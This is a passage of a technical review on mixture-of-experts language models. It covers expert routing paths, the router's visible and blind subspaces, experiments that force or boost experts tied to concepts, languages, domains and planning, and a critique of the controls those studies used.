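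The results for different kinds of fact also suggest that "places" would be a reasonable label to test next for expert 69. Its lead over the other active experts was largest for where people work (1.35), which administrative region a place belongs to (1.16) and where organisations have their headquarters (0.99). It had no lead for the genre of a work and was slightly behind for the position an athlete plays. Each of these figures rests on only five to seven facts.

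## Forcing tokens onto a chosen expert path

The sequence of experts a token passes through, called its expert path, may have a single role even when each expert in it has several unrelated ones. Suppose an expert in one layer handles injuries and circuit diagrams, and an expert in the next layer handles injuries and legal citations. A token that goes through both is probably about an injury. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that single experts in mixture-of-experts models mix meanings, but expert paths group tokens by their function in the text. They only observed the router, but Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, then forced tokens onto such paths and measured what the model predicted and wrote.

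### What the router can read

The router computes $s = Wx$, so it responds only to the part of $x$ that lies in the space spanned by the rows of $W$. Ye and colleagues split the hidden state accordingly:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad x_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top x, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W$. For example, if $x$ has three numbers and a two-expert router has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third number is the blind part, and changing it doesn't change either logit. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, $x$ has 2,048 numbers and the router has 128 rows, so the visible part has at most 128 dimensions.

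By linear algebra, the blind part cannot affect the current layer's logits. But the selected experts take both parts of the vector as input, so the blind part in one layer can affect the visible part in the next.

The rest of the paper is observational. In six models, Ye and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict which expert the router would rank first. Probes given the visible part were right about 99 percent of the time for the same layer but only about 35 percent for the next. Probes given the blind part were right about two thirds of the time for either layer. The blind part has no influence on the current layer's choice, but it predicts that choice fairly well because it is correlated with the visible part.

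Another probe received only the 2 percent of dimensions with the largest average values and predicted the first-ranked expert with 38 to 78 percent accuracy. Ye and colleagues call these dimensions causally sufficient to drive routing, but they did not edit the dimensions, and a probe's accuracy shows only association. They also found that language, token identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers.

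### Paths that group tokens by function

The paper's main example is the colon. Ye and colleagues had language models write text in which a colon marks a type in program code (`a: int`), introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes (09:30). For 500 colons, they recorded the first-ranked expert in each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they plotted these paths, the paths for the three uses formed visibly different bundles.

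The token is the same in all three cases, but its context can explain the difference, as with the two senses of "carry". The plot shows that routing differs across the three uses, but not that the model needs different experts for them.

Ye and colleagues then grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens in a group had the same top-ranked expert in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

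To find out where these groups come from, the researchers clustered the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state separately, then grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters across the nine layers. An automated scorer rated at least 95 percent of the groups interpretable in all three cases. Ten tokens from a visible-part group included 4.3 different vocabulary items on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. On this evidence, the visible clusters are about as coherent as the others and more varied in wording, although the paper's abstract describes them as substantially more monosemantic.

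Paths would probably look more coherent than single experts even if the routers were random. With nine independent copies of the frozen two-expert router described earlier, two hidden states 18 degrees apart would have a 39 percent chance ($0.9^9$) of taking the same path, and two perpendicular states a 0.2 percent chance ($0.5^9$). Almost all states that share a path would therefore be similar. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states, but it explains the variety of wording less well, because the whole hidden state groups tokens mainly by word. A random subspace of the same size would have been a useful control, but Ye and colleagues do not report one.

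Researchers also disagree about whether single experts mix meanings. *RouterInterp* reports 11 feature clusters per expert, which supports the idea that they do, whereas Herbst and colleagues regard experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, found similar groups in models they trained. Some paths mostly carried punctuation, and others carried names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. The 7 million tokens they examined could take at most 7 million of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, so their finding that tokens use a tiny fraction of those paths would hold for any such sample. With ordinary routers, they measured a path entropy of 22.2 bits, compared with about 22.7 bits if every token had taken a different path, so most tokens probably shared their full path with few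 others or none.

Few of these fine distinctions seem necessary for good performance. Gu and colleagues took a model in which neighbouring layers share a router, found its most frequent paths early in training, and allowed only those from then on. The model averaged 48.9 percent on eight benchmarks with 500 paths and 46.2 percent with 10, compared with 48.7 percent without the restriction. The experts could adapt to the restriction during training, so this doesn't show the effect of changing the paths of a finished model. Learned routing did matter in this study. A model with frozen random routers reached a perplexity of 16.14, compared with 12.91 with learned ones, a much larger gap than Fan and colleagues found in their smaller models.

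### Building and forcing a path

Ye and colleagues suggest steering the choice of experts by editing the visible part of the hidden state, and leave open whether this would affect behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues edited the router logits instead, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B:

1. Choose exemplar tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion.
2. Run them through the model and record the first-ranked expert in every layer.
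3. In each layer, make the expert that ranks first for the most exemplars the target.
4. While the model generates text, add a constant $b$ to the target's router logit in each steered layer, and let the router select eight experts as usual.

In most experiments $b$ is 8 and the steered layers are 16 to 31. Before normalisation, a bias of 8 multiplies the target's weight by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

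The resulting path combines the most common expert in each layer, so it may not match the path of any exemplar. If three tokens follow the paths 1-1-2, 1-2-1 and 2-1-1 through three layers, the target path is 1-1-1, which none of them followed. In a typical layer, 47 percent of religion tokens went to the same expert, compared with 19 percent of generic tokens. Ye and colleagues use a stricter grouping, in which tokens must share the same expert in every layer examined.

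The exemplars also show where the model routes religion tokens when it reads them, but the steering applies when it generates text. Wang and colleagues found that a model's routes while reading a prompt do not predict its routes while generating the answer.

As a control, Athmaram and colleagues used a random path, drawing one expert per layer at random and applying the same bias. For concepts, they checked for simple repetition by building the path from Chinese tokens and measuring English words. They also measured a second list of words that they had not used to build the path.

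Editing the logits is meant to give every expert its usual input, so that any change in the output comes from the choice of experts. This is strictly true only in the first steered layer, because the edit there changes the residual stream that later layers take as input.

### Clock times and digits

In the first experiment, Athmaram and colleagues gave the model a variable name and a colon. The model would normally continue with a Python type, such as `int = 0`, but they forced the expert path for clock-time colons in layers 8 to 39. The three kinds of colon have different target experts in 26 of these 32 layers.

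Digits made up 8.7 percent of the characters in the native output, 79.2 percent with the clock-time path, and 1.8 percent with the random path. The paper highlights the 44-fold rise over the random path, which shows that it matters which experts are used. Compared with the native output, the clock-time path raised the share of digits about 9-fold. This rise is smaller because the random path removed about four fifths of the digits that the model would otherwise have written.

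The steered text consists of strings like "188108824081" and "120,3,4,5,8", which are not clock times. Ye and colleagues labeled this path by its function, separating hours from minutes, but forcing it mainly produces digits. The steering also applied to every generated token, not only the colon, so digits and letters went through experts chosen for colons. In all six combinations of a prompt from one use and a path from another, the target use's typical tokens rose to between 2 and 40 times their level under the random path.

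### Religion and money

Athmaram and colleagues built the religion path from 20 Chinese tokens and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as with the random path, and it rose on 54 of the 60 prompts. On the held-out list, it was 12.4 times as high and rose on 57 prompts. The religion path also produced a higher probability than each of 30 other random paths. The Chinese and English words have no tokens in common, so the model was not just repeating the exemplars.

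As with digits, the effect is smaller when measured against the native model. The paper doesn't give that ratio for this experiment, and its other figures are hard to reconcile. The religion path raised the probability to 0.0083. The native level was 0.0029 in a later experiment on 60 prompts, which would make the rise 2.9-fold. But the paper also reports a random path at 0.88 times the native level, which would make the rise 6.2-fold.

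The money path raised money words to 3.6 times their level under the random path, but had no effect on the held-out list. The text the model wrote was almost unchanged, with money words making up about 1 percent of it, no more than with the random path. Athmaram and colleagues also report little change in the text for religion.

### Steering only some of the tokens

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that forcing a path changes the text for digits but not for concepts because once the model has written a digit, the text so far makes another more likely. They tested this on 30 prompts by forcing the clock-time path for only some of the 12 generated tokens. The last column below gives the digit share expected if forcing affected only the tokens it was applied to, assuming all tokens are equally long.

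| Steered tokens | Measured digit share | Expected without carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | – |
| First only | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| First four | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Fifth to twelfth | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.79 | – |

Steering the first four tokens produces almost twice as many digits as expected without carry-over, so the model keeps writing digits after the steering stops. Steering from the fifth token onward produces fewer digits than expected, presumably because the model has already begun writing one type of output and the text so far makes continuing it more likely. Both results fit self-reinforcement, although steering the first token alone has only a modest lasting effect.

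Athmaram and colleagues did not run this test on concepts, so the other half of their explanation, that religion words don't reinforce themselves, is a hypothesis. The difference could also come from the size of the initial push. Forcing the clock-time path raised the probability of clock-time tokens to 0.457, while forcing the religion path raised the probability of religion words to 0.0083. At that rate, about 85 percent of 20-token texts would contain no religion word even if the model sampled words in proportion to their probability. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about reading probabilities applies here, since adding 2 to the score of a word that starts at 0.1 percent still leaves it below 1 percent. To separate the two explanations, researchers could begin the model's answer with a religion word and see whether more follow, with and without the forced path.

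### Which concepts respond

Athmaram and colleagues could strongly steer only two of nine concepts, religion and money. Religion words rose to 20 times their level under the random path, and money words to 6.3 times. Law words rose to 2.4 times, but the law path had no effect on the held-out list. The paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The multiple for religion was 7.1 in the cross-lingual test, compared with 20 here, so it depends heavily on the set-up.

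They also forced each concept's path and measured how likely it made the other concepts' words. The religion path raised the log-odds of religion words by 2.59 over the random path, making words this rare about 13 times as likely. But the nature path also raised the log-odds of religion words, by 1.67 (about 5 times as likely), and it made nature words less likely than the random path did. The law path raised the log-odds of religion words about as much as those of law words. Comparing the religion path only with a random path would miss these effects, because the random path's experts are not ones that any concept's tokens share. The religion path makes religion words about 2.5 times as likely as the nature path does.

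Athmaram and colleagues tested two explanations for the ranking and found support for neither. They predicted that concepts with distinctive word vectors would respond more strongly and that rare words might be easier to raise, but each measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with the effect. With nine concepts, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant, so these tests could have missed a moderate relationship. The effect also does not require exemplars to agree on an expert, since money words do so only 48 percent of the time.

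Forcing the time path failed, but in Ternovtsii and Bilak's small models, time words responded more strongly than any other category. Ternovtsii and Bilak picked their expert by the words it promotes, whereas Athmaram and colleagues picked experts by the tokens they receive. The role-playing expert that Herbst and colleagues examined shows that the tokens an expert receives can differ widely from the words it promotes. If the experts that receive medical tokens mostly promote other words, forcing tokens onto their path would not produce medical words. This could explain some of the failures, but nobody has tested it.

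### The gate-weight confound

The bias also gives the target expert far more weight than usual. An expert that the router ranks first without the bias has a gate weight of about 0.42. With the bias, the target's weight is about 0.96, so the layer's output comes almost entirely from that expert, even though the layer still runs seven others.

The strength of the bias matters even after the target expert ranks first. The target already ranked first in every steered layer at a bias of 6, yet raising the bias to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. If the target's weight is 0.96 at a bias of 8, the softmax implies a weight of about 0.76 at a bias of 6. The increase in bias then raises the target's weight by only about a quarter, but cuts the combined weight of the other experts by five sixths. Some of the extra effect may therefore come from reducing the other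 experts' contributions rather than from increasing the target's.

To separate the effect of which expert is used from the effect of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues routed tokens through either the religion expert or a random expert at a range of set weights. With the religion expert, the probability of religion words rose from 0.0025 at the lowest weight to 0.014 at the highest, compared with 0.0029 under native routing. With the random expert, it stayed at or below the native level at every weight. They also compared the fully biased religion path with paths made of other experts that run equally often, or whose outputs are equally large. The table gives the probability of religion words as a multiple of its value in the comparison, with 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them.

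| Religion experts forced with | Compared with | Main word list | Held-out list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight set to 0.42 | Native model | 3.45 (1.44 to 9.82) | 2.91 (0.76 to 5.52) |
| Weight set to 0.42 | Random path | 3.91 | – |
| Weight set to 0.125 | Native model | 0.95 (0.49 to 1.81) | – |
| Full bias | Frequency-matched experts | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Full bias | Norm-matched experts | 6.6 | 1.5 |

Which expert is used clearly matters. Giving a random expert a high weight does not increase religion words, and neither frequent use nor large outputs can account for the whole effect. The matched experts are better controls than random ones because they rule out specific alternative explanations, although the chosen expert's advantage over norm-matched experts shrinks to 1.5-fold on the held-out list.

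It is less clear whether the effect survives at natural weights. Athmaram and colleagues set the weight before the model renormalised the route, so the experts received more than the chosen value. A weight of 0.42 became 0.55, and a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, became 0.27. The paper defines gate weights after renormalisation. If its figure of 0.42 for a natural first choice follows that definition, the test at "0.42" used a larger weight than a first-choice expert normally gets. The natural value would then lie between 0.27, where the effect is absent, and 0.55, where it is present. Even at 0.55, the held-out result is not significant.

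Giving the forced expert a natural weight does not ensure that it suits its input, because the router would often have sent those tokens to other experts.

### Where in the network the effect arises

Forcing the clock-time path only in the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for the early layers and 0.088 for the late ones. For religion, Athmaram and colleagues steered one window of eight layers at a time. Steering two windows in the middle raised religion words to 3.5 and 8.4 times their level under the random path, and steering the other windows had no effect. All the windows are the same size, so the number of steered layers can't explain the difference.

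In the same layers, Ye and colleagues found the least information about language and token identity in the visible part of the hidden state. Consistent with this, Athmaram and colleagues could not steer the language of the output. They found different target experts for different languages in only three of the 16 middle layers, although they measured this at a single token position.

### Transfer to other models

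Athmaram and colleagues repeated parts of the study on three other models. They counted how many of six concepts had their own path and forced the religion path on 60 prompts.

| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

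Athmaram and colleagues conclude that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path, but the four models don't show that pattern. OLMoE has six distinct paths and a very weak effect, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three and a stronger effect. The paper describes the DeepSeek result as no effect, but the ratio of 0.2 means that religion words were one-fifth as likely as with the random path. They suggest that no single expert carries a concept in DeepSeek because the model uses small experts and shared experts that are always active.

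OLMoE needed a correction because it does not renormalise its gate weights. The weights of its eight selected experts normally sum to about 0.4, but the bias raised the sum to about 0.98, more than doubling the total weight on the experts' outputs. The clock-time path then had no effect on digits. When Athmaram and colleagues rescaled the weights to keep their sum at the native level, the digit share rose from 0.043 to 0.281, compared with 0.00 for the random path. The first experiment alone would have suggested that format steering fails in OLMoE, but the lack of effect was due to the size of the layer's output.

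Even with the correction, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The steered text was also very unlikely under the unmodified model, with an average loss of 5.9 nats per token, compared with 8.6 before the correction and 0.8 for the model's own text.

After the correction, forcing the religion path still did not make the model more likely to mention religion. The probability of religion words was 0.0030 with the religion path, which was higher than with the random path (0.0023) but slightly lower than in the native model (0.0032). A religion word appeared in 5 of 60 native outputs and 1 of 60 steered outputs.

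### Removing an expert from the path

Athmaram and colleagues first tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on these paths, using 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept. In one layer, they removed one target expert that the router had selected naturally and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert from outside the path.

Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did, but the difference was not significant (95 percent interval from a drop of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04). On 42 prompts with a control matched for output size, the difference was 0.09 points (interval from a drop of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24). The log-probability of the expected answer fell by 0.04 more than with the control, which was also not significant. Clock times showed no difference either, but the model gave the right tokens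 a probability of 99.98 percent without intervention, which left little room for a selective drop.

These results don't show that the path is unnecessary. The test removed only one expert from one layer, which is often harmless because of the other experts in that layer, while the forcing experiments changed 16 or more layers at once. Lu and colleagues found that only the selected pair of experts in Mixtral had a specific effect on factual recall, which is another reason to remove several experts together.

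Without evidence of necessity, a successful forced path can still mislead, because the edit may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily edits produce unnatural states. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although each coordinate is natural. A forced path may likewise combine natural parts into an unnatural state. Each target expert is part of the model, but the model would rarely run it at a weight of 0.96 through 16 layers on "Let me tell you about". Grant and colleagues add that such states are often harmless, and that the harm depends on the researcher's claim.

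Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this problem arises in dense models. They planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then trained a standard method to find edits that switch the model's answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits on a task about "he" and "she" relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits showed this kind of reliance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent in one version of the search that excluded the model's main mechanism. Liu and Chen detect such cases by holding later neurons within their range in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappears. Researchers could apply the same check to forced expert paths,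 although it often misses unnatural combinations of neurons that each stay within their own range.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, forcing tokens onto the clock-time path at a high gate weight is enough, together with the rest of the model, to make the model write digits. Forcing them onto the religion path is enough to make religion words more likely. These results don't establish that the model depends on the religion path when it writes about religion. Testing that would require removing the target experts in all 16 layers wherever the router selects them, on both religious and unrelated text. The test would compare the damage with that from removing the same number of active experts of similar weight.

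## Boosting and suppressing experts linked to a language, domain or kind of reasoning

Forcing a path can show that certain experts change which words a model writes. Some researchers have also asked whether changing the routing can improve its answers. If a model uses some experts more for mathematics than for other text, those experts may help with mathematics, and using them even more might raise its scores. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in languages other than English, where the models they studied mostly do worse.

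### Comparing routes across languages

They started from FLORES-200, a collection of texts translated into many languages, so that differences in routing could not come from differences in topic. Words do not line up one to one between translations. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore averaged the router's softmax values over all tokens of a text, which gives one distribution $q$ over the $N$ experts in each layer. They compared the English distribution with that of the translation by a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written as

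$$D = \frac{H(\bar q) - \bar H}{\log N - \bar H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a distribution (higher when it is more even), $\bar q$ is the average of the two distributions, and $\bar H$ is the average of their entropies. The result is 0 if the two languages use the experts identically, and 1 if they complement each other so exactly that their average is even. The denominator corrects for the routers becoming more decisive in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers.

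In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for all 12 languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle layers. The pattern was similar, though less clean, in gpt-oss-20b and in Phi-3.5-MoE, which runs two of its 16 experts per layer. Languages in which a model scored higher on reading comprehension were also routed more like English in the middle layers. The correlation between reading comprehension and divergence from English in those layers was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

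This correlation does not show that the routes cause the difference in ability. The router chooses experts based on the hidden states, and a model that is weak in Swahili will probably have different hidden states for a Swahili text and its English translation.

### Choosing experts and changing their logits

To find experts for a task, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how often each expert ran on English text from the task and subtracted how often it ran on the general English texts in FLORES. An expert that runs for 45 percent of tokens in mathematics problems and 10 percent of general tokens scores 0.35. They selected experts that scored above a threshold, usually around 0.3. They found multilingual experts the same way, by comparing other languages with English. At a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models was both a multilingual expert and an expert for mathematics or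 medicine.

They then changed the selected experts' router logits in one of two ways. The soft intervention adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the token's logits:

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \,\mathrm{sd}(s)$$

Routers differ in the scale of their logits, so measuring the boost in standard deviations makes a given $\lambda$ comparable across them. The experiments mostly used $\lambda = 0.5$, which is a mild boost. If the 128 logits in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B follow a bell curve, the cutoff for the top eight is about 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, so the boost brings an expert into the route only if it already ranked among roughly the top 19. If an expert is already in the route, the boost only raises its gate weight.

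The hard intervention boosts an expert by setting its logit to the highest value of any expert for that token, and suppresses it by setting the logit to the lowest value. This method comes from Fayyaz and colleagues' work on steering models by activating and deactivating experts.

Activating an expert is a stronger intervention than deactivating it. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs for one token in 16. Deactivating it changes the routing of only that token, for which the router uses the ninth-ranked expert instead. Activating it changes the routing of the other 15 tokens, where it takes one of the eight places and gets as much gate weight as the router's first choice. A high gate weight can have effects of its own, as in the forced-path experiments.

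### Accuracy by model, task and language

Bandarkar and colleagues tested the models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems per language, and on the medicine questions of Global-MMLU, of which there are 420 per language, all multiple-choice. They boosted the task experts only in the middle layers, which they identified from the divergence curves. Counting from 1, these were layers 8 to 35 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 to 17 of 32 in Phi-3.5-MoE, and 4 to 19 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b. The table shows average accuracy across the non-English languages.

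| Model | Task | Experts boosted | Intervention | Before | After | Languages up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics | 9 | hard | 68.9% | 71.5% | 7 / 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mathematics | 22 | soft | 76.4% | 78.0% | 8 / 1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Mathematics | 12 | soft | 57.5% | 58.9% | 7 / 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medicine | 6 | soft | 63.8% | 64.5% | 10 / 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 23 | hard | 68.2% | 69.1% | 11 / 3 |
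| Phi-3.5-MoE | Medicine | 2 | soft | 57.8% | 58.8% | 11 / 2 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Accuracy rose in 54 of the 72 combinations of model, task and language and fell in 12. Bandarkar and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant across languages. The result for any one language is much less certain. If the intervention randomly changed the outcome of one in ten mathematics problems, a score based on 250 problems would typically move by about 2 points.

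The largest average gain, in gpt-oss-20b, comes mostly from Swahili (52.4 to 62.0 percent), German (69.2 to 76.8) and Russian (70.4 to 76.0). The other seven languages gained half a point on average, though Chinese lost 2.8. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Thai lost 4.4 points. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and the type of intervention, so both differ between rows. They do not describe a separate set of problems for the tuning, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several settings.

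English text already activates these experts, so boosting them should help less in English. As expected, it did, with English accuracy changing by between −2.4 and +0.7 points across the six tests. In mathematics, the limited gain could be because English scores were already 88 percent or higher, but in medicine they were between 75 and 83 percent, which left room to improve.

### Other layers, other experts and random ones

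Moving the boost slightly outside the chosen layers lowered accuracy instead of raising it. Boosting multilingual experts also lowered accuracy. Adding that boost in the early and late layers to the main intervention tended to cancel its gain.

Bandarkar and colleagues had tried suppression first, and it never improved accuracy. They could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or many task experts in the early and late layers, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead suppressed task experts in the middle layers or multilingual experts in the early and late layers. It also fell substantially when they suppressed either kind of expert in all layers or in random subsets of the layers. They also write that random changes to the router generally lower accuracy, but they give no figures for boosting random experts as strongly as the task experts.

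That comparison is the most important test of the claim. The accuracy gains show that the intervention is useful, but unless equally strong boosts to other experts fail, they don't support the idea that these experts do mathematics. Any small boost in the middle layers might help some languages, for instance by making routing depend less on the language of the text. The failed boosts to multilingual experts count against this possibility, but without numbers it is hard to know whether those boosts were equally strong.

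Matching the strength of a boost is also hard, because the same boost changes routing more for some experts than for others. A hard boost to an expert that already runs for 40 percent of tokens changes the routes of the other 60 percent. The same boost to a random expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B changes about 94 percent of routes, so it may fail simply because it disrupts more. A soft boost could have the opposite problem, since a random expert may usually rank too low to be selected even with the boost. A good control would match the number of experts, their layers, how many routes change and how much gate weight the boosted experts gain.

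### Masking a language's own experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, masked experts exclusive to one language in five early, five middle or five late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared the effect with that of masking the experts of other languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if it was among the 15 most used for that language in its layer and the language accounted for more than 40 percent of its total use across ten languages.

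In the early layers, masking a language's own experts cut accuracy on MGSM from 54.8 to 6.8 percent for Swahili and from 84.8 to 53.6 percent for Bengali, but hardly affected Spanish or English. In the middle layers, masking lowered average accuracy by only 0.9 points. In the late layers, it mainly changed the language of the answer. The share of French problems answered in French fell from 88.0 to 3.6 percent, while accuracy on those problems rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.0 percent. The share of German problems answered in German fell from 86.0 to 12.4 percent. Masking the late experts of other languages changed these shares by 0.2 points or less on average. The late-layer effect on output language may help explain why Athmaram and colleagues could not steer that language from the middle layers.

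The control has a familiar weakness, since experts exclusive to Korean or Swahili seldom run on French text. A stronger control would mask experts that run often for French but are not exclusive to it. Still, the late-layer result does not look like general damage, because the model kept solving the problems and lost only the language. The early-layer result is less specific, since masking Bengali's early experts also lowered Swahili accuracy by 20.4 points, and masking Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy by 12.0, although the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts.

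Chen, Cai and colleagues also boosted middle-layer experts associated with English, which raised average accuracy in six other languages from 80.8 to 82.7 percent. The gain is similar to those Bandarkar and colleagues found, but almost two thirds of it came from Swahili, and the reported figures are for the boost strength that worked best.

### Domain experts

In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) answer their title's question with a yes, whereas *RouterInterp* rejects what it calls the domain specialisation hypothesis, in which each expert serves a single coherent domain. Do and colleagues choose experts in two steps. They first mark between 15 and 50 percent of the tokens in a domain's questions as domain-specific, namely those whose embeddings have the most influence on the model's loss. Then they score each expert by

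$$g = f\,(q - (1 - q)) = f\,(2q - 1)$$

where $f$ is how often the expert runs in the domain and $q$ is the share of its tokens that are domain-specific.

If fewer than half of an expert's tokens are domain-specific, the bracket in this score is negative, so running more often lowers the score. Of two experts with $q = 0.2$, one that runs for 20 percent of tokens scores −0.12, while one that runs for 1 percent scores −0.006 and ranks higher.

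The intervention multiplies the router weights of the top-scoring experts by a constant. To test whether domain experts exist, Do and colleagues tripled the weight of the single top-scoring expert in each of ten models, using a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions. All ten models improved. This shows that boosting one expert can help, but not that the expert's domain is the reason, because Do and colleagues did not boost randomly chosen experts or test the biology experts on mathematics questions.

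In the larger tests, they boosted about 1 percent of all experts. They compared the results with those of the original model, fine-tuning, and RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts associated with words that mark thinking. RICE was included as a competing method, but it is also an imperfect control because it selects experts for a different reason. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry.

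| Model | Original | Thinking experts (RICE) | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 82.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4% | 61.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 81.7% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 66.1% | 66.9% | 69.6% |

In what looks like the study's strongest result, boosting the domain experts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger OpenAI model, by over 14 points. Boosting the thinking experts alone raised it by 12 points, so most of the gain does not depend on choosing experts for the domain. Fine-tuning reached 81.2 percent. The result for gpt-oss-20b is better evidence that the choice matters, because boosting the thinking experts lowered that model's accuracy. The two methods apply the boost differently, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expert choice for either model.

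The tuning experiments, on biology questions with gpt-oss-20b, raise further doubts. Boosting the top 5 or top 10 experts lowered accuracy from 76.4 to about 73.5 percent, boosting the top 20 raised it to 78.7, and boosting the top 50 lowered it to 74.1. If the score identified the most helpful experts, the first few should help most. Multiplying the weights of the top 20 by 0.1, which ought to weaken those experts, gave 77.0 percent, exactly the same as multiplying them by 10. (If the code multiplies raw logits instead of positive weights, the effect depends on the sign: multiplying a negative logit by 10 pushes the expert further down.)

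Some of the other reported gains come from only a few questions. The instruct version of Qwen3-30B improved from 68.4 to 73.7 percent on the biology part of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. These scores fit a set of 19 questions, so the gain would be one more correct answer. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the same model improved from 56.7 to 70.0 percent, which is four more problems solved.

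Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, report similar effects in older models, including Mixtral. They multiplied the logits of selected experts by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. In a DeepSeek model, strengthening the domain experts raised accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8 to 62.4 percent, and weakening them lowered it to 55.6 percent. Opposite effects from opposite changes are better evidence than a gain alone, but weakening any set of frequently used experts might lower accuracy.

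### Experts linked to planning

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, used a random control with the same intervention, and measured both the length and the accuracy of the answer. Models trained to reason at length often find an answer early and then check it repeatedly. To find experts involved in this, they had GPT-5.5 label every sentence in the models' reasoning as one of six behaviours, such as planning, execution or reflection. They scored each expert by how much more often it ran during one behaviour than in the dataset overall. They then tried different behaviours and numbers of experts on development problems, either boosting or suppressing the experts, and kept the best combination for the test.

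All the selected combinations suppress planning experts by setting their logits below the lowest in the layer. Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened output in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. In gpt-oss-120b, output shrank by 30.9 to 56.0 percent and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Asking the model to be brief saved fewer tokens in every case.

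Suppressing equally many random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases and often lowered accuracy. The random sets therefore included experts that the model uses, and general disruption cannot explain the savings in output length. However, the random experts were not matched for how heavily the model uses them. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top ten experts for a behaviour such as planning carried 15 to 23 percent of the routing weight, compared with 8 percent for ten experts under even routing. The researchers also picked the planning experts as the best of many candidates but did not search for the best random set. Testing many random sets on the development problems and keeping the best one would make the comparison fairer.

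Experts linked to other behaviours are a more demanding comparison because they also run often during reasoning. On 100 mathematics problems, suppressing 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened the output by 22 percent. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5 percent, restatement experts by 1 percent and execution experts by 52 percent. The sets differed in size, but only suppressing the planning experts shortened the output, which suggests that the link to planning matters.

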